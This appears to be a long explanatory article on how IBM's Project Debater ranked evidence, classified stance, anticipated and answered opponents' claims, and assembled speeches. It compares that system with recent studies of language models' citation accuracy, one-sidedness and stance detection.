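On topics it hadn't seen in training, the network picked the preferred sentence 73% of the time. Choosing the longer sentence was right 53% of the time, and choosing the one that looked more like evidence was right 59% of the time, so looking like evidence and being convincing are largely different qualities. The labellers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.33, and the 73% was measured only on pairs with a reasonably clear winner.

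IBM's expert labellers said they considered how reliable the source was, how specific and significant the information was, and how strong the wording was. Words such as "found", "conducted" and "supreme" (as in Supreme Court) were more common in the winning sentences. Some of these preferences are sensible, but they can also reward an impressive name. In an example from Slonim's tutorial, on whether to abandon artificial intelligence, the network preferred a sentence in which *The Wall Street Journal* reported evidence that the technology will bring wealth and jobs. A poll in which 53% of people in China expected new jobs ranked lower. The poll is weak evidence about future employment, but the newspaper sentence doesn't specify its evidence.

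Gleize and colleagues also trained the network on an older collection of arguments, where labellers explained their choices. When labellers preferred an argument because it was balanced and covered several viewpoints, the network made 57% more errors than a rule that chose the longer argument. Such cases made up only 3% of the collection, so the network may just have had too few examples. A ranking tool trained on this kind of data could still rank the sentences that a fair account most needs too low.

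### How accurate evidence can mislead

Ein-Dor and colleagues' system had no way to check whether a sentence was true, although they suggested that it could help people examine common beliefs and might ease some concerns about fake news. The network's only input was the sentence and the motion, so it couldn't check how many people had taken part in a study, whether the study had a comparison group or whether later research had contradicted it. For example, the sentence about blood donors' lower risk of heart attacks counts as evidence, even though donors might have fewer heart attacks only because people have to be fairly healthy to give blood.

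The system didn't check whether a study was typical. It removed any sentence that shared at least 80% of its main words with a higher-ranked one, but several newspapers may report the same study, and a reworded report could remain and appear to describe a second study.

The selection can mislead even if every sentence is true and describes a different study. Suppose researchers have done 100 studies on whether children who attend preschool get better grades at age ten.

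| Result | Studies | Average number of children per study | Sentences in the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grades | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| No clear difference | 60 | 600 | 0 |
| Worse grades | 10 | 300 | 0 |

A speaker in favour of subsidies uses ten sentences, each accurately reporting a different one of the 30 favourable studies. The audience hears only about studies that found a benefit, although 70 of the 100 found none. If the speaker had picked ten studies at random, about three would have been favourable, and the chance of all ten being favourable would have been about one in 576,000. The favourable studies were also small and together included only 6% of the children. Yet a fact-checker would find no false sentence in the speech, and its precision by IBM's measure would be 100%.

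A larger archive makes this easier, because there are more favourable studies to choose from. The speaker could correct the impression by reporting that 30 of the 100 studies found better grades. The search could find a sentence saying so if a newspaper had covered a review of all the studies. However, the software would give that sentence no more weight than a report of a single study, and a speaker for the motion would have good reason to leave it out.

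### How language models handle evidence

Project Debater copied its evidence from newspapers with little change, so its sentences nearly always matched their sources. Large language models write their own sentences about the evidence they find. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, used teams of them to compete in full-length policy debates, a more demanding format than Project Debater's. A language model can select evidence as unfairly as Project Debater could, and it can also cite a source for a statement that the source doesn't support.

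Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found both problems in AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search the web in several steps and write a long report with citations. They split each answer into statements and used a language model to check them against the pages the tool had listed. On debate questions whose wording leaned towards one side, they called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. Even by this lenient test, 54.7% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot.

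In *DeepTRACE*, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, and 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's deep research reports had no support in any of the listed sources. An unsupported statement can still be true, and the figure depends on a model whose judgments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human checkers. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't open. *DeepTRACE* also found that the research tools were less overconfident than ordinary AI search. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) points to other audits, in which some search tools gave citations that users couldn't click or answered from the model's memory without searching the web.

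These failures could come from poor searching or from poor use of good material. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) isolated the second possibility by giving models conflicting pages on 100 disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They then split each answer into claims and counted those that at least one page supported and at least one contradicted. A claim that acknowledged the disagreement didn't count, because pages on both sides would support part of it.

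By this measure, 51% of the claims from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini conflicted with some of the supplied pages, as did 53% from the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% from the open model Qwen3-32B. Prompts meant to make the answers more balanced hardly helped. The strongest prompt lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's figure to 50% but raised Qwen's to 56%. All three are small models, so the strongest models might do better. But the search can't explain the result, because the models were given the opposing pages before they wrote.

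A citation check would miss much of this, since at least one page supported each of these claims. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes a broader check of whether the citations support an answer's words and whether the answer preserves the important relationships in its sources. Its software can apply the rules consistently, but the paper does not establish how often real answers omit something important. Measuring that would require independent human judgements.

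Liu and colleagues had more success with specific feedback. When they told a model which of its claims conflicted with the evidence, its answers became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. However, most of those questions have a correct answer, so the same feedback might help less with policy disputes.

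## Stance: deciding which side a sentence is on

A speaker can't use a claim or piece of evidence without knowing which side it helps, so Project Debater had to work out the stance of every sentence it found, for or against the motion.

Stance is different from *sentiment*, which is whether a sentence is positive or negative about something. "Boxing remains the 8th most deadly sport" and "Children with many siblings receive fewer resources" are both negative, but the first supports a ban on boxing and the second supports China's one-child policy. A program that treated every negative sentence as an objection would put both on the wrong side.

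### Three questions and a multiplication

Bar-Haim, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Stance Classification of Context-Dependent Claims*, split the problem into three questions:

1. What is the claim's *target*, the thing it praises or criticises?
2. Is the claim positive or negative about that target?
3. Does a view of the claim's target imply the same view of the motion's target, or the opposite one?

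In the third question, two targets are *consistent* if a view of one implies the same view of the other, and *contrastive* if it implies the opposite. For example, freedom of speech is consistent with free discussion and contrastive with censorship.

The answers become numbers, and multiplying them gives the stance:

stance = s_c × R × s_m

Here s_c is the claim's sentiment towards its target and s_m is the motion's sentiment towards its own target, each +1 or −1. R is +1 if the targets are consistent and −1 if they are contrastive. A result of +1 means the claim supports the motion, and −1 means it contests it.

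| Motion | Claim | s_c | R | s_m | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban boxing | Boxing remains the 8th most deadly sport | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 (for) |
| Embrace the free market | Government intervention is important for safeguarding against monopoly formation | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 (against) |
| Support the one-child policy | Children with many siblings receive fewer resources | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 (for) |

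The boxing claim and its motion are both negative about boxing, so they agree. In the free-market example, from the 2021 slides by Slonim's team, the claim and the motion have contrasting targets. Both are positive, but the claim praises government intervention, which people usually see as the alternative to a free market, so it contests the motion.

The researchers first tested the formula with human labels, using 2,394 claims on 55 motions from Wikipedia articles. Five people judged which side each claim was on, and labellers separately marked its target, sentiment and relation to the motion. These three labels could be applied to 94.4% of the claims, and for 99.6% of those the formula gave the same side as the direct judgement. The remaining 5.6% had no clear target of the right kind. One such claim, opposing a ban on selling violent games to minors, was that parents, not bureaucrats,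 should decide what suits their children.

### How accurate the software was

The formula works if the three answers are right, but the software often got them wrong. It chose the target from the claim's noun phrases and picked exactly the right one 75% of the time. For sentiment, it looked up words in a list of positive and negative terms, gave more weight to those near the target, and reversed the sign after expressions such as "not" or "lack of".

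Detecting contrast between targets was the hardest part. The software took some of its clues from 2.2 billion search-engine queries, which included phrases like "free trade vs protectionism". But only a fifth of the claims had contrasting targets, so a program that always answered "consistent" would be right about 80% of the time, and the software couldn't beat that overall. The team therefore used its answer only as a measure of confidence, with R between 0 and 1. Because R couldn't be negative, the software would still put the free-market claim on the wrong side, but ideally with a score low enough for the system to discard it.

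Accuracy therefore depended on *coverage*, the share of claims that the system classified instead of discarding. The table compares the system with a simpler classifier that used the claim's words and their overall sentiment, and with an improved version from later in 2017. Always choosing the more common side would have been right 52% of the time.

| Coverage | Simpler classifier | Three-question system | Improved version |
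|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 85% | 95% |
| 30% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 81% |
| 70% | 69% | 70% | 76% |
| 100% | 63% | 63% | 69% |

*Improving Claim Stance Classification with Lexical Knowledge Expansion and Context Utilization* (Bar-Haim, Edelstein and colleagues, 2017) describes the improved version. The original system found no usable sentiment in more than a fifth of the claims, partly because its list of 6,789 words was too short. The team trained a classifier on the 4,861 most common of these words to guess the sentiment of new words from how Wikipedia articles use them. This produced a list of 28,670 words, and the system could then classify 98% of the claims.

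Some claims, such as "The people, not the members of one family, should be sovereign", take a side without any emotional language, so the team also added context. The new version used the rest of the sentence, the surrounding sentences and claims, and the section heading, such as "Criticism" or "Advantages". In sections with several claims, 88% of the claims shared the majority's sentiment. The method ignored neighbouring text after words like "however", but it could still push a claim that differed from the rest towards the majority's side.

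For the 2019 debate, the team made the problem easier by requiring every sentence to mention the concept in the motion. This fixed the target in advance, and handwritten rules detected contrasting phrases such as "the alternatives to fossil fuel". Evidence needed extra rules. If a study "found no evidence" that violent games caused aggression, the software classified the sentiment of the part about games causing aggression and then reversed it. Two separate sentiment programs also had to give the same result for evidence. At 90% coverage, precision was 95% for claims, 91% for studies and 90% for expert opinions.

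These figures are much better than those from 2017, though the sentences were simpler and the team had about ten times as much training data. Even so, if a speech used ten studies, each with an independent 91% chance of being on the right side, there would be a 61% chance that at least one helped the opponent. By 2021, the team had replaced this method with a version of BERT trained on about 386,000 pairs of arguments and topics, which was right about 92% of the time on arguments that people had written.

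The team also tried inferring stance from what was known about the speaker. It is hard to tell which side a passage by Richard Dawkins about "who designed the designer" is on from its wording alone, but Wikipedia describes him as an atheist. The team collected 104,000 such positions on 114 subjects from Wikipedia's categories of people. Assuming that a speaker's words match their known position is sensible for Dawkins on atheism, but it would fail whenever someone criticised an argument from their own side.

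### Topic expansion and its stance rules

A search that only accepts text mentioning the motion's own concept misses arguments about alternatives, broader ideas and specific examples. *From Surrogacy to Adoption; From Bitcoin to Cryptocurrency* (Bar-Haim, Krieger and colleagues, 2019) calls the search for related concepts *topic expansion*. Slonim and colleagues give the example of a debate on the American two-party system, where Project Debater might also look for arguments about multi-party systems.

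If the motion is to keep the two-party system, a sentence praising multi-party elections counts against it, and one complaining about unstable coalitions counts in its favour. The software therefore has to reverse the stance of everything it finds under the added concept. In a debate on alternative medicine, it might add homeopathy, but it should leave the stance unchanged because an argument for homeopathy is usually an argument for alternative medicine. Each added concept therefore needs its own rule for whether to reverse the stance, which plays the same role as R in the formula.

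The software found possible alternatives in search queries containing phrases such as "X vs Y", and broader or narrower concepts in newspaper phrases such as "X such as Y". People judged about 3,000 of its suggestions and accepted 49% of the consistent concepts but only 19% of the contrasting ones. Wrestling, for example, doesn't work as a contrast with boxing because most arguments about one apply equally to the other, whereas dictatorship is a useful contrast with democracy. With a trained classifier and a threshold set for 80% precision, the software could offer a consistent concept for 38% of the test topics and a contrasting one for only 9%.

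Even a correct rule may work for only one side. For example, someone arguing against atheism could say that Christians are happier than atheists, but criticising Christianity helps a defender of atheism less, because a person who rejects atheism could choose another religion. The labellers recorded this difference, but the classifier ignored it and treated a concept as good if it worked for either side.

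### Two sides collected, one side spoken

Project Debater kept the other side's claims to prepare its replies, so if it mislabelled an opposing sentence as supporting its own side, it could put that sentence in its speech and leave it off the list of things the opponent might say.

In 2017, Bar-Haim and colleagues also intended the labels to be used to show people the pros and cons of a proposal before they made a decision. Two lists of arguments give a reader a fuller picture than a speech for one side does, but they have no place for a view that is neither for nor against.

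### What a for-or-against label loses

Four people might respond to "We should subsidize preschool" like this:

| Response | Likely label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, if the preschools have to hire qualified teachers | For | The condition, without which this person might oppose it |
| It helps poor children, but most of the money would go to families who can already pay | Against | The benefit the person accepts |
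| Give the money to parents and let them choose | Against | A different proposal |
| Subsidise it for low-income families only | For or against | Where the person would draw the line |

The second and third people would end up on the same list, although the second worries about who gets the money and the third wants parents to decide how to spend it. If the government restricted the subsidy to poor families, the second person might switch sides, but the third probably wouldn't.

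In the IBM data, one claim against the one-child policy is that if an only child can't care for older relatives, those relatives may lack support. The label "against" is right, but it doesn't include the condition. Someone who made this argument might accept the policy if the state paid for old people's care.

Software can also lose a mixed view when it splits a sentence into claims. In one example from the follow-up paper, the writer says adoption can give children stable families but might not be the best option immediately after a trauma. The dataset lists these as two claims with opposite sentiment. Both could be useful in a debate, but separately they look like the opinions of two people who disagree, when the writer's point was about timing.

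The system's scores don't solve this, even though they range continuously from −1 to +1. A score near zero indicates low confidence about the side, and doesn't measure how moderate the writer is. A balanced sentence may score near zero because its positive and negative words cancel out, and a strict threshold would then remove it. If the words don't quite cancel, the ones nearer the target determine the side.

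Many newer datasets add a third label, "neutral", but it usually covers too much. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to use "neutral" for texts with no clear stance, irrelevant texts, plain information and anything too ambiguous to classify. A carefully qualified opinion could therefore get the same label as an off-topic remark. A fuller record would need separate fields for the conditions someone sets, the parts of a proposal they accept and any alternative they prefer.

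### Large language models and stance

Large language models can now classify stance from written instructions, and the best ones rarely confuse the two sides. Li and colleagues tested several on 2,584 comments from Chinese conversations, where a reply often makes sense only in light of earlier remarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 74.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Only 35 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors swapped "for" and "against", and the other 620 involved "neutral". The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

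On a set of English texts, GPT-5.6 scored 78.5%, slightly below the 79.3% of a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) also used a small trained model, to sort documents as for, against or neutral. The model was right 90.5% of the time on subjects it hadn't seen in training, although the researchers had planted the 588 test documents for an experiment.

Indirect opinions are harder to classify. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, scored texts for difficulty, including how far their sentiment differed from their stance, and tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The models chose "against" too often on easier posts and defaulted to "none" on the hardest. GPT-4o mini answered "none" for about 1% of the easier posts on Twitter and 75% of the hardest, many of which did take a side. Fifteen techniques, including debates between models, mostly reduced one kind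 of error while increasing the other. These models are old by 2026 standards, but the pattern fits GPT-5.6's trouble with "neutral". A summary that relied on such labels could easily leave out people who express themselves through irony or hints.

Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings. *PolitiSky24* (2025), a collection of American political posts, attributes about a quarter of a language model's mistakes to the subjectivity of the task.

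Accuracy also varies by subject. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 web documents about eight policy areas. Precision ranged from 85% on environmental protection to 69% on law and order. The two human labellers also agreed less about law and order, so that subject may be harder to judge. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used three language models to judge the stance of other models' answers. They agreed least on Russia and Ukraine, where the Chinese model DeepSeek differed most from the other two. The choice of judge can therefore change the result, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which model was right.

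Errors can also skew results towards one political side. Ceron and colleagues used a pair of models to sort news articles as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the pair found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If there were equal numbers of each, a reader relying on these results would wrongly conclude that the right had published more. The gap was smaller for web documents, at 89% and 81%. The researchers excluded centrist and non-political texts from their analysis, though they acknowledged that centrism is also a political position.

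A writer's style can also affect the label. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 tended to associate simple writing with support for marijuana. They also found only small differences between posts in African American English and standard American English.

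## Prepared arguments and replies to the opponent

Project Debater's search of the newspapers mostly found sentences that named the subject of the motion, so it could miss obvious arguments that didn't. The tutorial by Slonim's team gives the example of a debate on telemedicine, in which a speaker might say that people always worry about new technologies but that progress depends on them. Points like this came from the argument knowledge base, which also held replies to the arguments an opponent was likely to make.

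### Arguments that recur

Competitive debaters often have only a few minutes, without internet access, to prepare for a subject they know little about. They therefore use arguments that fit many subjects, which they call arguing from "first principles". For example, a ban may create a black market, where the product is less safe and criminals profit, so it may be better for the product to be legal and regulated. A debater can use this argument against banning pornography or in favour of legalising the organ trade, but it makes little sense against a ban on breastfeeding in public.

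In *Argument Invention from First Principles*, Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019) set out to write down these recurring arguments and match them to new motions automatically. They group the arguments into *classes of principled arguments*. Each class is a pair (A, M), where A is a set of arguments, M is a set of motions, and a speaker could plausibly use any argument in A when debating any motion in M. In the paper, each A contains two short claims that take opposite sides on a theme. The table paraphrases five of the 37 classes.

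| Class | One side | Other side | Motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black market | Bans make harmful things harder to get | Bans backfire and increase demand | 35 |
| Clean energy | Fighting climate change requires clean energy | Environmental concerns burden the economy | 25 |
| Subsidies | The spending would benefit society | Public money has better uses | 70 |
| Welfare state | The state must provide for people's security | State welfare makes the problem worse | 30 |
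| Conservatism | The current system works, and change is risky | It is time to try something new | 211 |

The team preferred pairs of claims that most people would accept but weigh differently. For example, most people agree that climate change is a problem and that moving to clean energy costs money, but they disagree about which matters more.

Two people drafted about 60 classes after looking at 100 motions, and two of the researchers cut the list to 37. Each class had to have two opposing claims and at least three motions that weren't too similar. To check that the classes didn't only suit the first 100 motions, the same two people tried them on 589 new ones. Of the new motions, 85% fitted at least one class, compared with 92% of the original ones. The average motion belonged to about two classes.

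Professional debaters also use these arguments. People who listened to or read 184 recorded speeches on motions with a matching class found at least one of the prepared claims in 87% of them. But speakers usually only implied the claim, and only 10% of the speeches stated one outright. The share of speeches with a prepared claim falls to 62% without three very general classes: Conservatism, Fixable (whether to repair something or get rid of it) and Framework (whether it works at all).

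### Matching a new motion to its classes

The matching software treats a motion as an action and a topic, such as "ban" and "smoking". Bilu and colleagues tried several ways of using these. One program used only the action, calculating how often earlier motions with the same action belonged to each class. Another found up to five earlier motions with the most similar topics and checked which classes they belonged to. A third used logistic regression to combine 17 measures, including how close the motion's wording was to a handpicked list of Wikipedia titles for the class. The team also combined all the methods by giving each class its highest score from any of them.

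The researchers tested the software on each of the 689 motions in turn, training it on the other 688 and predicting the classes of the one left out. With the threshold set so that the combined method suggested a class for half the motions, its top suggestion was right 86% of the time. Always suggesting Conservatism, the largest class, would have been right 30% of the time. Without the three general classes, the figures were 75% and 12%.

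Once the system has matched a class, every text in that class becomes a candidate for the speech. The system selects the texts whose meaning is most closely related to the motion. It judges this partly with a program trained on about 19,000 pairs of Wikipedia concepts that people had rated for relatedness.

The classes in the finished system contained much more than two claims. Writers also supplied openings, quotations, jokes, standard examples and closing words. For a debate on telemedicine, the Technology class provided an opening in which Project Debater said it had faith in technology and was a prime example of its power. In some texts, Project Debater predicted what the opponent would "likely say" and answered it before the opponent had spoken.

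A wrong match could therefore badly damage a speech. For one of the 36 motions that Slonim and colleagues examined closely, badly fitting classes filled the speeches with irrelevant material. Even a reasonable match could produce an absurd sentence, because many texts had a blank where the topic was inserted. One template produced the passable argument "People enjoy gambling therefore we should attempt to fix it rather than eliminate it", but it also produced "People enjoy assisted suicide".

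### How the system replied

Project Debater prepared its possible replies before the opponent spoke, and then looked for a reason to use them. The process had five steps:

1. List claims the opponent might make. These came from mined newspaper claims on the opposing side, from the knowledge base and, for the few motions it covered, from the debating website iDebate.
2. Turn the opponent's speech into text with IBM's Watson speech recognition. A neural network then divided the text into sentences and added punctuation.
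3. Compare the speech with the list to decide which claims the opponent had made.
4. Choose replies. A claim from the knowledge base already had a reply attached, and so did one from iDebate. For a mined claim, the system looked for newspaper evidence that mentioned the same concepts and took the other side.
5. Look for certain emotionally loaded words common in debates, such as "harmful". These triggered a simpler reply built from a prepared pattern, even if the system hadn't recognised a whole claim.

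The team stored each possible reply as a unit with three parts. In the telemedicine example, the software listens for the idea of "degraded care". If the opponent raises it, the software tells the audience that the opponent thinks telemedicine offers worse care than traditional medicine, then replies that comparative studies found no correlation between telemedicine and patients' prognosis.

The system restates the opponent's claim in its own prepared words. Lavee, Orbach and colleagues (2019) give a practical reason for this in *Towards Effective Rebuttal*. People hesitate and repeat themselves when they speak, and the speech recognition got about 7% of the words wrong in the study's recordings, so a direct quotation could easily have come out garbled.

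Some of the replies were very general. One prepared reply to the black-market argument is that it may have some truth, but this shouldn't stop people from doing what is right. That reply could be used against almost any practical objection, and it doesn't address whether a black market would appear or how dangerous it would be.

### Listening for claims

For this to work, opponents have to make the claims on the list, and the software has to detect them. IBM's team tested both using speeches by experienced debaters.

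Mirkin, Moshkowich and colleagues (2018), in *Listening Comprehension over Argumentative Content*, took their candidate claims from iDebate. They recorded 200 speeches on 50 motions and had people mark which of the website's arguments each speaker had made. iDebate covers a limited number of subjects, so Lavee and colleagues tried claims mined from newspapers instead, with 400 speeches on 200 topics. The mining software found candidates for 93.5% of these topics, while the earlier iDebate collection had arguments for only 39%.

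Orbach, Bilu and colleagues (2019), in *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, reused the first 200 speeches, this time with claims that didn't depend on the topic. An expert debater wrote 39 claims with replies, without seeing the motions. The team edited them and added some opposite claims, for a total of 55 claim-and-reply pairs.

| | Mirkin and colleagues | Lavee and colleagues | Orbach and colleagues |
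|---|---|---|---|
| Source of claims | iDebate | Newspapers | Expert debater |
| Candidate claims per speech | 4.4 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Share of candidates that speakers made | 40.3% | 34.7% | 41% |
| Share that speakers made explicitly | Not measured | 5.6% | 7% |
| Speeches with at least one candidate | 86.5% | 87.3% | 100% |

Opponents are fairly predictable, at least in the sense that nearly every speech contains something from a prepared list. Surprisingly, speakers were about as likely to make any given general claim as any given iDebate argument written for that motion. The list of general claims was longer, so each speech contained more of them.

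Speakers rarely used anything like the prepared wording. One claim in Lavee and colleagues' data is that compulsory voting is undemocratic. A speaker who calls forcing everyone to vote "undemocratic" makes the claim explicitly. Another speaker never mentions democracy but argues that people have a right not to vote and that the state shouldn't penalise anyone who has a reason to stay at home. The labellers counted this as making the claim implicitly. People often disagreed about such cases. In Orbach and colleagues' study, agreement on whether a speaker had made a claim was only 0.37 on the kappa scale.

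The task was even harder for software. Mirkin and colleagues' best method turned each sentence of the speech, and the full text of the iDebate argument, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If any sentence was close enough to the argument, the program counted the argument as one the speaker had made. It was right 64.6% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 39.8% of the time, so always answering "no" would have been right 60.2% of the time, only 4.4 percentage points less than the program.

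Lavee and colleagues measured how often each method scored a claim the speaker made above one the speaker didn't make. Random guessing would score 0.5. Simple comparisons of meaning scored a little over 0.62 on the training speeches, while the two methods that learned from labelled examples scored no more than 0.57.

Orbach and colleagues then found that a program could do better by ignoring the speech. For each general claim, they calculated how often debaters had made it in speeches on other motions, and predicted that the opponent would make the most common ones. This method scored an F1 of 0.78, while one that compared the claims with the speech scored 0.64. A version of BERT did not beat it either, but the researchers had trained BERT only on explicit mentions, and most mentions in the test were implicit.

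The score was high partly because the claims were so general. When the researchers kept only the most confident fifth of the predictions, 83% were correct, but five claims made up 77% of them. Orbach and colleagues didn't think guessing was a good solution by itself, since it gives nearly the same answer to every opponent. Still, a debating system that guesses can often reply to something its opponent said without processing any of the speech.

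Labellers looked at 103 cases in which a speaker had made one of the general claims, and in 87% of them a majority found the prepared reply plausible. Most of the other replies failed because they didn't suit the topic. In a debate about goal-line technology, which tells football referees whether the ball has crossed the line, one claim was that the technology would cause greater problems in the future. The prepared reply was that governments have an obligation to their citizens "in the here and now".

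Orbach and colleagues report that a more elaborate version of this approach was a key part of Project Debater's replies to Natarajan in 2019. The accuracy figures come from simple first attempts at the task, so they don't measure the live system's accuracy.

### An exchange from the preschool debate

Project Debater opened the 2019 debate by arguing that subsidised preschool helps people in poverty, produces better students and helps lower crime, as Synced (2019) summarised it. Natarajan replied that subsidies too often work as "politically motivated giveaways to the middle class", in the words of the news site TheNewsGuru. He also argued that some people would still be "priced out" of preschool, according to excerpts published by MPR News (2019). His objection was specifically that much of the money would miss the people who needed it most.

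In its rebuttal, Project Debater said it sometimes listened to opponents and wondered "what do they want? Would they prefer poor people on their doorsteps", begging for money. The wording would fit almost any debate about welfare, which suggests it came from the knowledge base. The knowledge base's texts for the Subsidies and Welfare state classes could cover much of Natarajan's case in advance.

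| Natarajan's point | Closest claim in the two classes | What the claim misses |
|---|---|---|
| The middle class often gets the benefit | Public money has better uses | Who receives the money |
| Some people would still be priced out | State welfare makes the problem worse | His concern that poor families would be left out |

The system correctly anticipated an argument about poverty and public spending, but missed that Natarajan was using poor families as a reason to oppose the subsidy. Its reply suits an opponent who doesn't want to help the poor, whereas Natarajan was saying that this policy wouldn't help them enough. Anyone who heard only the reply would have got his position nearly backwards. A better reply would have given evidence that poor children do get places when the government subsidises preschool, or offered to limit the subsidy to poor families.

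The system came closer to answering the opponent when it said its intention was not "to leave a suitcase full of money for everyone to grab at will", which at least concerns who gets the money. However, this only denies the accusation and doesn't explain how the subsidy would avoid the problem.

The knowledge base should have suited this opponent. The journalist Ronald Bailey, discussing the transcript, noted that Natarajan mostly answered the system's research findings with arguments from principle. The team had tried to collect arguments of this kind in advance. The two classes shown here are only part of what the system had, and its mined claims may have included something closer to what he said. But a closer claim would have helped only if the software had recognised it in his speech and had a suitable reply.

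### Answering a claim and understanding an argument

To answer an anticipated claim, the system had to identify roughly what the opponent was talking about and give the matching reply. This didn't require working out why the opponent believed the claim or how it connected to the rest of the speech. Human debaters also prepare stock replies, which is fine in a debate because speakers can choose which points to answer. But a person who is listening can also notice when the opponent has changed the usual argument, and adjust the reply.

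The difference matters more if the aim is to state somebody's view fairly. The speaker who defended the right not to vote may think that compulsory voting is democratic, because an elected parliament can pass it, but that it restricts individual freedom. "Compulsory voting is undemocratic" is close enough to the speaker's argument for the system to reply sensibly, but it would be a poor summary of the speaker's view, and the system would have presented it to the audience as the speaker's own claim.

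The 87% figure for plausible replies doesn't cover this problem, because Orbach and colleagues asked whether the reply made sense as an answer to the claim in the context of the speech, not whether the claim fairly stated the speaker's position.

The experiments measured how many of the listed claims appeared in a speech, but not how many of the speaker's arguments were missing from the list. This gap hardly matters to a debater, but it could matter to someone representing the speaker's view, because the missing arguments might be what distinguishes this speaker from everyone else on the same side.

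Large language models can read the whole transcript and write a reply to it, so they avoid the main limitation of Project Debater's method, which is its need for a list of expected claims. In Roush and colleagues' policy debating system, teams of these models also criticise one another's work. However, a model that writes a relevant reply could still misstate the view it is replying to.

Researchers can test the two abilities separately. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) measured how debates with language models affected people's beliefs. It then compared models' assessments of the transcripts with human judgements, including whether an argument had premises and how strong it was. A more direct test of fairness would be to have a model restate an opponent's argument and ask the opponent whether the restatement is right. In its listening experiments, IBM relied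 on other people's judgements of the speeches and didn't ask the speakers whether the matched claims were what they had meant.

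## Turning selected sentences into a spoken speech

After Project Debater had searched the newspapers, sorted the sentences by stance and matched the motion to its prepared texts, it usually had more material than it could use. According to TALP, a language technology research centre in Barcelona, the search could return a few hundred relevant pieces of text for a speech of about four minutes. The debate construction module selected from these and arranged them in an order that listeners could follow. It worked mostly by fixed rules and generated very little new text.

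### From loose sentences to paragraphs

According to the tutorial by Slonim's team, the module first discarded sentences because of low confidence that they were claims or evidence, low confidence about which side they supported, unsuitable length, or inappropriate content or style.

Next, the module removed repetitions. It compared sentences using *word2vec*, which gives each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. It then grouped sentences that were nearly the same and kept one from each group.

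It then grouped the remaining arguments more loosely, by subject. One measure of similarity between two sentences was how closely related their Wikipedia concepts were. The team also trained a neural network on 1.78 million sets of three Wikipedia sentences, two from the same section of an article and one from a different section. The network learned to place the two from the same section closer together. Nobody had to label these examples, because Wikipedia's editors had already divided the articles by subject.

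Each group also needed a name, so that the speech could introduce it. The module looked for a Wikipedia concept that was both common in the group and *enriched* there, meaning that it appeared more often in the group than in the arguments as a whole. Suppose the system has 60 arguments for banning trans fats and has put 12 of them in one group:

| Concept | In the group | In all arguments | Enrichment |
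|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat | 12 of 12 | 60 of 60 | 1 |
| Infertility | 9 of 12 | 10 of 60 | 4.5 |
| Sperm bank | 1 of 12 | 1 of 60 | 5 |

"Trans fat" doesn't work as a name for one group because every group is about trans fats. "Sperm bank" has the highest enrichment but describes only one argument, so the module needs the second condition to select "infertility". Where possible, the module also found a *theme claim*, a simple claim connecting the theme to the motion, such as "casinos bring crime".

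Finally, the module chose which groups to use and which arguments to take from each. Slonim and colleagues say it was designed to select varied, high-quality arguments that reflected each group's theme. It scored quality with the network that Gleize and colleagues had trained to predict which evidence people find more convincing.

### Six sentences, two paragraphs

The tutorial sorts six sentences in favour of banning trans fats into three themes. They are shortened here.

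| Theme | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | A new study found that eating trans fats raises the risk of depression | Trans fats can worsen the brain damage and manic behaviour that amphetamine abuse causes |
| Fertility | A study found that junk food high in trans fats can damage young men's sperm | Research from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) linked trans fats to infertility in women |
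| Children's health | Too much trans fat in an infant's diet may affect the brain and eyes | Trans fats can be bad for children's health |

If the speech has room for only two themes, the module might drop children's health, because neither sentence names a study or an authority. The other four sentences could then become two paragraphs like these, which follow the pattern of the system's real speeches:

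> Let me start with mental health. A new study found that eating trans fats raises the risk of depression. They can also worsen the brain damage and manic behaviour that amphetamine abuse causes. Now let me turn to fertility. A study found that junk food high in trans fats can damage young men's sperm. Research from the FDA also linked trans fats to infertility in women.

The paragraphs are easy to follow, but they leave out the only sentence that mentions how much trans fat a person eats. The heading "mental health" also makes the amphetamine finding sound as if it applies to everyone.

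### Rephrasing and the template

Sentences from different articles rarely fit together as they stand, so the team wrote 62 small programs to rephrase them. Some replaced a repeated noun with "it" or "they", and others joined several short arguments into one sentence. Another explained who a speaker was. In the tutorial's example, Bryan Caplan calls higher education a waste of time and money. The program took his position, economics professor at George Mason University, from elsewhere in the same article and added it after his name. When a long quotation named its speaker only at the end, a program moved the name to the beginning, because listeners can't look ahead.

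The system then filled in a template with ten parts. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a study of how well language models judge speeches, includes the full texts of some of Project Debater's opening speeches in its data. The speech in favour of banning casinos follows the template closely.

| Part of the template | In the casino speech |
|---|---|
| 1. Greeting | Thanks for the opportunity to speak |
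| 2. Definition of the topic | None |
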